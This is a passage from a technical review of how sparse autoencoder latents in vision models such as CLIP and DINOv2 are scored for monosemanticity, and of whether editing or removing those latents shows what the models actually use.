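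Label-free scores are meant to separate the two cases by comparing the images that activate a latent. SPARC's label purity serves a similar purpose but needs labels.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, reasoned that if a latent stands for one thing, the images that activate it should resemble one another. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures resemblance with a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2:

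1. For every pair of images n and m, compute the cosine similarity s_nm of their embeddings from the encoder.
2. Rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest in the image set is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled value ã_n.
3. Give each pair the weight r_nm = ã_n × ã_m, which is large only if both images activate the latent strongly.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

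MS = Σ_{n<m} r_nm s_nm / Σ_{n<m} r_nm

Suppose a larger set includes two photographs of koalas, A and B, and one of a ruler, C. One latent has rescaled activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 on A, B and C, and another has 1.0, 0.1 and 0.8. Counting only these three images, the scores are:

| Pair | Similarity | Weight, first latent | Weight, second latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
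| A and C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| MS | | 0.76 | 0.19 |

The first latent responds mainly to koalas and the second to an unrelated pair, so the first scores much higher.

### SAE latents and CLIP's own neurons

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP ViT-L, with about 20 active latents per image. For the 768 numbers of CLIP's final embedding, Pach and colleagues report these scores:

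| Number of latents | BatchTopK, mean | BatchTopK, best | Matryoshka, mean | Matryoshka, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

CLIP's own neurons in that layer average 0.0135, and the best one rounds to 0.01. About 90% of the Matryoshka latents score higher than the neurons even when there are only 768 latents, the same as the number of neurons, so sparsity raises the score without any extra units.

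The neurons probably look worse than they are, though, because of the rescaling in step 2. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so those images get no weight, but a neuron has a positive or negative value on every image. If a neuron's values form a bell curve reaching four standard deviations either side of the mean, rescaling puts the average image at 0.5 and an image two standard deviations above the mean at only 0.75. Nearly every pair of images then counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of all pairs, whatever the neuron's top images show. The small standard deviation of the neurons' published scores, 0.0002, fits this explanation. Comparing only the few images with the highest values for each neuron would be fairer.

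As the dictionary grows, the best score keeps rising, but the mean score peaks at 3,072 latents. Part of the rise in the best score may come from latents that are active on very few images. With 49,152 latents and 20 active per image, the average latent is active on about 20 of 50,000 images, and some must be active on far fewer. A latent that responded to just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The lowest scores also fall from 0.01 to about −0.1, as expected when scores are averaged over few images.

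Allowing fewer active latents per image raises the mean. With 12,288 latents, the mean is 0.07 for 50 active latents, 0.19 for 10 and 0.37 for one. The share of variance that the SAE reconstructs falls from 75% to 61% to 31%. With one active latent per image, an SAE does little more than group similar images, so it's unsurprising that the groups are coherent.

### Do people agree with the score?

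To check MS against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked which grid's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The study collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions from 71 participants. The majority answer matched the MS ranking on 82.8% of questions. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

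The overall agreement figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in MS, but large ones are uncommon. In the Matryoshka SAE with the highest mean MS, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, agreement was only about 66% to 71%. MS is good at separating very coherent latents from incoherent ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two middling latents is more coherent.

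*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that MS did not correlate with how well a description of a latent predicts its activations. In this test, a language model generates a description from captions of image patches and the latent's activation on each patch. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on patches of other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The researchers checked this method in a user study and applied it to SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. They also found that the established metrics did not correlate with one another.

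Both results can be right. Sixteen photographs of koalas in eucalyptus trees look alike, but a person could still be unsure whether the latent responds to the koala, the leaves or the grey fur, and so predict the wrong patches.

### Crowded embeddings inflate the score

MS also depends on the encoder that measures similarity. In some encoders, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images look similar. Filus and Pokuciński measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The mean cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. In their tests, MS was also highest with CLIP as the similarity encoder and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE came from.

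This is because a latent that gives every pair of images the same weight still gets an MS equal to the average similarity of all pairs. With CLIP as the encoder, such a latent would score 0.52 on Mini-ImageNet without detecting anything.

If crowding simply adds a common part to every embedding, it raises MS scores without changing their order. A similarity of s becomes m + (1 − m)s, where m is the floor, and MS changes in the same way. With m = 0.52, the two latents in the koala example would go from 0.76 and 0.19 to 0.89 and 0.61.

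The results for CLIP's SAEs roughly fit this simple model. For the Matryoshka SAE with 3,072 latents, Pach and colleagues report a mean MS of 0.23 when DINOv2 measures similarity and 0.62 when CLIP ViT-B does. The floors, estimated from CLIP's neurons, are 0.01 and 0.48. Rescaling the scores so that the floor is 0 and the maximum is 1 gives means of 0.22 and 0.27, which removes most of the difference. In the user study, scores from the two encoders also matched people's judgments about equally often. So crowding makes raw scores from different encoders incomparable, but it seems to have much less effect on rankings made with one encoder.

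Even a score above the floor doesn't show that the SAE has learned anything, because MS barely separated trained SAEs from untrained ones in tests by Klotz and colleagues. Looking at the images doesn't always tell the two apart either. Korznikov and colleagues did not always see a sharp difference between images for trained and random latents on CLIP.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor a separate encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) compares images by the latents they activate, using a similarity measure from the psychologist Amos Tversky:

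1. Count a latent as active on an image if its value exceeds that latent's mean on the training images. Let B_n be the set of latents active on image n.
2. Take up to 1,000 random pairs of images that both activate the latent to be scored.
3. For each pair, compute

T = |B_n ∩ B_m| / (|B_n ∩ B_m| + α|B_n \ B_m| + β|B_m \ B_n|)

4. Average T over the pairs.

The numerator counts the latents active on both images, and the other two terms count those active on only one. With α = β = 1, as in the paper, T is the Jaccard index.

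Suppose a latent for wings is active on two birds and an aeroplane. The first bird activates latents for wings, beak, feathers and sky. The second activates wings, beak, feathers and water, and the aeroplane activates wings, sky, metal and runway. The birds share three of the five latents active on either of them, so T = 3/5 = 0.60. The aeroplane's similarity is 2/6 = 0.33 to the first bird and 1/7 = 0.14 to the second. The wing latent scores 0.36, the mean of these three similarities, while a latent active only on the two birds would score 0.60.

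The example also shows that the score can mark down a good detector. A latent that responded to wings of every kind would detect one concept well, but it would score lower because wings appear in different settings. MS has the same problem because it compares whole images. Both scores favour concepts that come with a typical scene, such as hockey, over ones that can appear anywhere, such as stripes or the colour red.

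If an SAE contains several near-duplicate latents, they activate together and raise one another's TMS. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the base model's embeddings vary within the set of active images. TMS also depends on how many latents each image activates. Two images that share only the latent being scored have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05, if each activates 10 latents, but 1/127, or 0.008, if each activates 64. For comparison, the mean TMS of one DINOv3 SAE was 0.084. The formula may therefore account for part of the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for TopK SAEs with 10 active latents.

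The two scores often rank latents similarly. Across 18 SAEs for each model, the rank correlation between TMS and MS ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2, and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The lowest CLIP values, 0.22 to 0.35, come from BatchTopK SAEs with 10 active latents, which also reconstruct CLIP's embeddings relatively poorly. With 64 active latents, the correlations for the same encoder are 0.78 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński attribute CLIP's wider range to its crowded embeddings, but if crowding just raises all similarities by the same amount, it can't change a ranking. The quality of the BatchTopK SAEs may explain the low correlations as much as the encoder does.

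In one case where the scores conflicted, a DINOv3 latent was most active on a mix of animals, textures, boats and food. Its TMS was 0.05, but its MS was about 0.3. The low TMS seems closer to what a person would conclude from those pictures.

### Deleting the latents for a class

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether SAEs with higher scores make concepts easier to remove. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on the latents to recognise the 100 Mini-ImageNet classes. They then zeroed the N latents with the largest weights for a class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. If a few latents carry most of the information about a class, accuracy should fall sharply even for small N.

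The table gives the correlation, across the 18 SAEs for each model, between an SAE's mean score and the fall in accuracy.

| Latents deleted | DINOv3, TMS | DINOv3, MS | CLIP, TMS | CLIP, MS | BLIP2, TMS | BLIP2, MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

For small deletions, both scores predict the effect well. TMS does better for CLIP and MS for DINOv3, as one would expect if crowding harms MS. These differences are uncertain because with only 18 SAEs, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.86.

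Sparsity, rather than coherence, could also explain these correlations. Deleting one of 10 latents active on an image removes more of the classifier's evidence than deleting one of 64. Both scores also tend to be higher in sparser SAEs. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would separate the two explanations.

### Local patches or the whole image

If a latent's top images all show dogs, it could respond to the whole animal or only to fur, and both MS and TMS could be high either way. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use this example in *Beyond Semantics* to argue that a latent's name should account for its information scope, meaning how much of the image contributes to its activation.

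They estimate scope for SAEs on CLIP's patch vectors by shifting the image slightly:

1. Take the five images that activate the latent most strongly.
2. From each, cut two crops that differ by one patch horizontally and vertically. For CLIP ViT-B/16, with its 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 identical patches.
3. Map the latent's activation over the shared patches in each crop, and rescale each map to sum to 1.
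4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the maps, the least average distance that activation must move to turn one map into the other.
5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images.

The result is the Contextual Dependency Score. If all the activation stays on the dog's ear, the score is 0. If it moves six patches across and eight down, the distance is 10 patches, which is divided by the grid's diagonal of 18.4 patches to give a score of 0.54. Ro and colleagues call latents with low scores local and those with high scores global. For ViT-B/16, the threshold is 0.14, or about 2.6 patches, and 7,247 of 24,576 latents are global.

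Global latents are most active on a few patch vectors with unusually large norms. Earlier research found that these outliers often lie in plain background and carry information about the whole image. A latent for a type of scene might therefore appear on a heat map as a bright spot on an empty patch of sky, and someone naming it from the map would wrongly label it "sky".

Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from the patch embeddings and training new linear classifiers. For ViT-B/16, removing the local group reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and a standard segmentation score from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the global group slightly improved both. The local group is more than twice as large, which probably explains some of the difference. In the CLIP model with the largest input images, removing either group improved ImageNet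 accuracy, so global latents aren't simply noise. DINOv2's segmentation score similarly fell from 25.3 to 15.5 without the local group and rose to 26.1 without the global one.

The score doesn't show whether the latent detects "dog" or "fur", though. It measures whether the activation stays in place, not how much of the picture the model used to produce it. In a vision transformer, every patch vector can include information from all the others, so a latent could always be active on the dog's nose and still depend on the whole animal. Pictures of hairless dogs and fur rugs would be a better test.

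### A pure latent can miss most cats

Neither MS nor TMS measures recall, because images that don't activate the latent don't enter the calculation. In MS, any pair with such an image has a weight of zero. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 1,000 cats. One latent responds only to close-ups of tabbies, while another responds to almost all the cats and a few foxes. Suppose also that each latent is either on or off. The similarity is 0.8 between two tabby close-ups, 0.5 on average between two of the cats that activate the second latent, and 0 for any pair that includes a fox.

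| | Tabby close-ups | Cats in general |
|---|---|---|
| Active on cats | 100 | 950 |
| Active on foxes | 0 | 50 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Recall for "cat" | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| F1 for "cat" | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| MS | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The first latent has a much higher MS than the second, and people comparing their top images would probably rank them the same way. But as a cat detector, the first latent misses 900 of the 1,000 cats. Its MS would be the same if there were 10,000 cats and it missed 9,900.

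High coherence and low recall can also both result from a latent being active on very few images. For CLIP, the highest mean MS came from the SAE with 12,288 latents and one active latent per image. The average latent in such an SAE would be active on only about four of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so it could find at most about 8% of a 50-image class.

Language models provide direct evidence that latents can look pure and still miss similar cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor resemblance to the originals does not seem to explain the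 misses, since people in a blind check rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

Most of the interpretable latents passed, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces part of this problem in TopK SAEs to rare latents whose values lie just above the cutoff for the top k, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Vision latents might be affected in the same way by a small change in a photograph.

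Sensitivity does not measure recall for a human concept, because the new texts imitate whatever already activates the latent. A visual version of the test would run the tabby latent on more tabby close-ups, and the latent could activate on all of them while missing 90% of cats.

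## Whether the model uses what a latent detects

A cat latent is part of the SAE, which researchers train after DINO or CLIP is finished. The model computes the same outputs without the SAE. A good probe score shows that the latent's direction correlates with a label, but the model may not use that direction, or the latent may track something that accompanies the concept, such as the pasture in images of cows.

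To find out whether the model uses what a latent detects, an experimenter has to change the latent inside the model and watch the output. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs instead, which tests what a latent detects. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* deleted latents from the input of a separately trained classifier, which tests whether that classifier uses them, not whether DINO or CLIP does.

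### What an edit measures that a probe cannot

Suppose latent j has the value z_j and the decoder direction d_j, and the experimenter sets it to zero. If the experimenter also adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, the embedding x becomes

x′ = x − z_j d_j

A linear classifier that scores a class as w · x then changes its score by

−z_j (w · d_j)

The probe measures only z_j, the latent's activation. Suppose a pasture latent has the value 2 on 90% of cow photographs and is zero on 90% of the others. It detects cows with 90% accuracy whether or not the classifier uses it. The classifier's use of the latent depends on w · d_j, the dot product of its cow weights and the latent's decoder direction. Where the latent has the value 2, removing it lowers the cow score by 1 if w · d_j is 0.5, but leaves the score unchanged if w · d_j is 0.

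When more layers follow the edit, the gradient of the output replaces w, at least for small edits. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of the point. Because natural inputs vary along only some directions, two models can agree on all of those inputs and still respond differently to an edit that leaves those directions. Without further assumptions about the model, no correlation or probe coefficient determines the size or even the sign of such an edit's effect.

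This was tested in three families of language models by zeroing single latents. When zeroing a latent had an effect, gradients predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance, probably in part because it read only the last position in the text and so predicted no change for latents active only elsewhere. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, removing the latent that a discovery score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

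### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues edited one latent at a time. For CLIP, they used an SAE with 24,576 latents on the patch vectors of layer 11 (of 12), and a linear classifier that recognised the 200 CUB bird species with 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed a latent for blue feathers, the prediction for a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a dark necklace changed the prediction for a Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. An edit that only damaged the embedding would be unlikely to produce mistakes that match the suppressed feature.

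For DINOv2, a trained linear head assigned each patch one of 151 classes. Suppressing a sand latent in every patch changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" but left the labels in the rest of the picture unchanged. Suppressing a car latent removed the cars and a van from the head's labeling of a street scene.

The stable labels elsewhere are weaker evidence of precision than they look. If suppression means setting the latent to zero, it doesn't directly change patches where the latent was already inactive. Those patches can change only through attention in the last layer.

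Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, so a poor reconstruction can't explain the changes. Their examples show that editing one latent can work, but they found these latents by browsing and don't report a success rate or a comparison with random latents.

### How many CLIP latents can steer the output

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured this for thousands of latents in CLIP ViT-B/32, again one at a time. They set each latent to a fixed value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a list of 5,000 words changed. The steerability score is the squared change in probability, summed over the words and averaged over images. If an edit moves all the probability equally onto n words, the score is about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words.

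At a value of 150, 1,322 of 12,000 latents from layer 11 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that nearly all the probability went to one word, such as "dragon". Another latent spread the probability across words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

The score measures how concentrated the effect is, so a latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two related words. The promoted word also doesn't have to match what the latent detects. The edit is also extreme. Joseph and colleagues chose a strength of 150 because higher values had no further effect, and at that strength the added vector probably overrides most of the information from the photograph. Unrelated words necessarily lose probability, so the test can't show whether a milder edit would leave their probabilities unchanged.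 The paper's tables give no reconstruction figure for the ReLU SAE in this experiment, but a TopK SAE at the same layer left 22% of the variance unexplained.

Joseph and colleagues used CLIP's own neurons as the control. A quarter of the latents (12,288) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50. The neurons therefore gave access to about six times as many words per unit. The paper also reports that 10–15% of each were steerable. The SAE's advantage here is that it offers many more directions to try.

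Whether good detectors are also good levers is a separate matter, and Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested it on all 65,536 latents of an SAE on a larger CLIP model. They named each latent after the concept that best fit its activations across many images, and scored the fit. They then set the latent to a fixed value in every patch of a blank white image and asked LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's patch vectors, to describe the image in one word. The steering score was the similarity between that word and the latent's name. Dividing the latents at the average of each score gives:

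| | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits poorly | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Name fits well | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Of the latents with a well-fitting name, 49% steered strongly, compared with 41% of the rest. So a latent's fit with a concept is a surprisingly weak predictor of its effect on the output. But one-word answers are a noisy measure, and noise would make any real relationship look weaker.

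Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a similar set-up to name latents. They steer one latent on an empty image and have a language model describe the image. Their best descriptions came from combining this method with the images that activate the latent most, which suggests the two kinds of evidence are partly independent.

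### Removing hair colour and written words

Joseph and colleagues also removed groups of latents to correct CLIP's mistakes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with gender and can mislead a gender classifier. In Waterbirds, the background misleads a classifier that distinguishes land birds from water birds. They selected latents that were more active on average when the misleading attribute was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy for the group of photographs with the most errors. Under the strict rule, they chose the selection threshold that gave the best results overall and for this group. Under the relaxed rule, accuracy in other groups could fall by up to 4%. The table shows the best result over all layers and SAEs.

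| Units set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected latents | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The random latents are a weak control. In a TopK SAE with 64 of 49,152 latents active, the average latent is inactive on 99.9% of vectors, so setting a few random ones to zero usually changes nothing. Selected neurons are a better comparison, and the latents clearly outperform them under the relaxed rule. But the latents were chosen from up to five SAEs per layer, while the neurons came from one set. The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 photographs. If so, the gain is six photographs under the strict rule and 16 under the relaxed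 rule.

A larger edit targeted typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" on a picture of something else makes CLIP label it a tiger. Removing 495 latents that responded to written words raised accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

These gains come from groups of latents, so they don't show what any single latent does. The steering method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) has the same limitation because it amplifies all of an image's active latents together.

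### The same latents before and after adaptation

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used their SAE, PatchSAE, which has 49,152 latents and takes all the vectors from layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16 as input. For each ImageNet class, they counted how many patches in the training images activated each latent and selected the k latents with the highest counts. They then removed either these latents or all the others, and had CLIP classify the images by comparing their embeddings with those of the class names.

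Removing a class's top latents lowered accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random latents, or of the latents most often active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large. The control with the most often active latents is more informative, because those latents are active on many pictures, so removing them changes the embedding.

CLIP ran on the SAE's reconstruction in this experiment. With every latent kept, its accuracy was 64.82%, compared with 68.25% for the original model, so imperfect reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Removing every latent reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

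Lim and colleagues apparently applied each class's selection of latents only to photographs of that class. If so, keeping only the top latents partly reveals the correct class, since a photograph of a hen keeps only the latents typical of hens. The accuracy figures also wouldn't show whether removing the hen latents makes CLIP worse at recognising geese.

Their comparison of CLIP before and after adaptation separates detection from use more directly. The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds learned vectors to the inputs of both encoders and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the same SAE can be applied to both versions. For the classes used in adaptation, the table shows the average number of top latents per class that stayed highly active, dropped out or newly appeared.

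| Dataset | Stayed | Dropped out | Appeared | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On Flowers102, adaptation raised accuracy by 32 points while the top latents stayed almost exactly the same. A single-unit probe on one of these latents would probably score about the same before and after, even though the model's predictions changed a great deal. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes, with EuroSAT as a partial exception. Their counts record how often a latent is active, not how strongly, so some changes may be missing from the table. MaPLe also changes the embeddings of the class names, so part of the new mapping from concepts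 to classes may be in those embeddings.

Whether the model uses a latent therefore depends on which output is examined. Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025), in *From What to How*, used gradients to estimate how much each CLIP latent contributes to individual predictions. They found hundreds of influential latents with unexpected meanings, linked for example to ambiguous words, writing in the image and quirks of the dataset. Classifiers based on CLIP's text embeddings were less prone to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. The pasture latent could thus matter much more to a trained cow classifier than to CLIP's own comparison of an image with "a photo of a cow".

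### Would another direction have worked as well?

Editing along a latent's direction can change the model's output even if the model responds mainly to another direction that partly overlaps it. Suppose the cow classifier's weight vector w has length 1. An edit of length 2 along w changes the score by 2, and an edit of the same length along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to w changes it by 1.2. Either could flip a close decision. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 to w, so the same edit would change the score by less than 0.1. A latent would therefore beat random directions whether the model responds mainly to the latent's direction or to one that partly overlaps it.

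Random directions are also a weak baseline for detection. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found 479 SAE latents in DINOv2 that each covered a whole WordNet category of ImageNet classes, compared with 6 among the same number of random vectors.

A fairer control matches how much the embeddings vary along each direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for dense-probe directions in transformers, comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing each of 200 random directions of similar variance. Removing the probe direction always did more damage than removing any of the 200, but it did not erase the target. A model can therefore carry a concept along several directions, so an edit that fails to change the output does not prove that the model doesn't use the concept. The number of directions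 removed also matters. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports that removing many random directions from CLIP ViT-L/14 greatly reduces its accuracy, but removing the same number of directions that carry only noise does not.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether a latent from another training run would have had the same effect. Li trained five SAEs for each setting, paired their latents by decoder direction, and removed each member of a pair separately from DINOv2 or SigLIP. If the two removals change the model's output by δ and δ′, the error is

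ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over images, and the pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Each removal subtracts only the latent's own contribution, so what the SAE failed to reconstruct (5% to 11% of the variance) stays in place.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 3,072 latents. With 6,144 latents, the share in that DINOv2 layer fell to 41%, so smaller dictionaries are more repeatable in their effects as well as in their directions. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, when Li shuffled the pairs, or when Li kept the decoder directions but swapped the encoder patterns that determine when each latent is active.

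Therefore, neither an arbitrary direction nor the right direction applied to the wrong patches can replace a latent. But in three of these four settings, most latents had no counterpart with nearly the same effect in another run. Li also couldn't tell whether the latents that passed keep the same names across runs, because the object labels covered too few of them.

Stevens, Joseph, Lim and their colleagues did not compare a latent with a dense-probe direction for the same concept, which would be the most useful control. CelebA would suit this test well. One could fit a linear probe for blond hair and remove its direction from CLIP, then separately remove the best single latent for blond hair, with both edits changing the embeddings by the same amount on average. One would then compare gender accuracy in the worst group and accuracy on unrelated attributes, such as glasses. If the probe's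 direction did just as well on both, the latent would be a convenient direction to edit, but only one of several. If the latent corrected the gender errors with less damage to the other attributes, that would be evidence that the SAE had found a direction the model uses as a unit.
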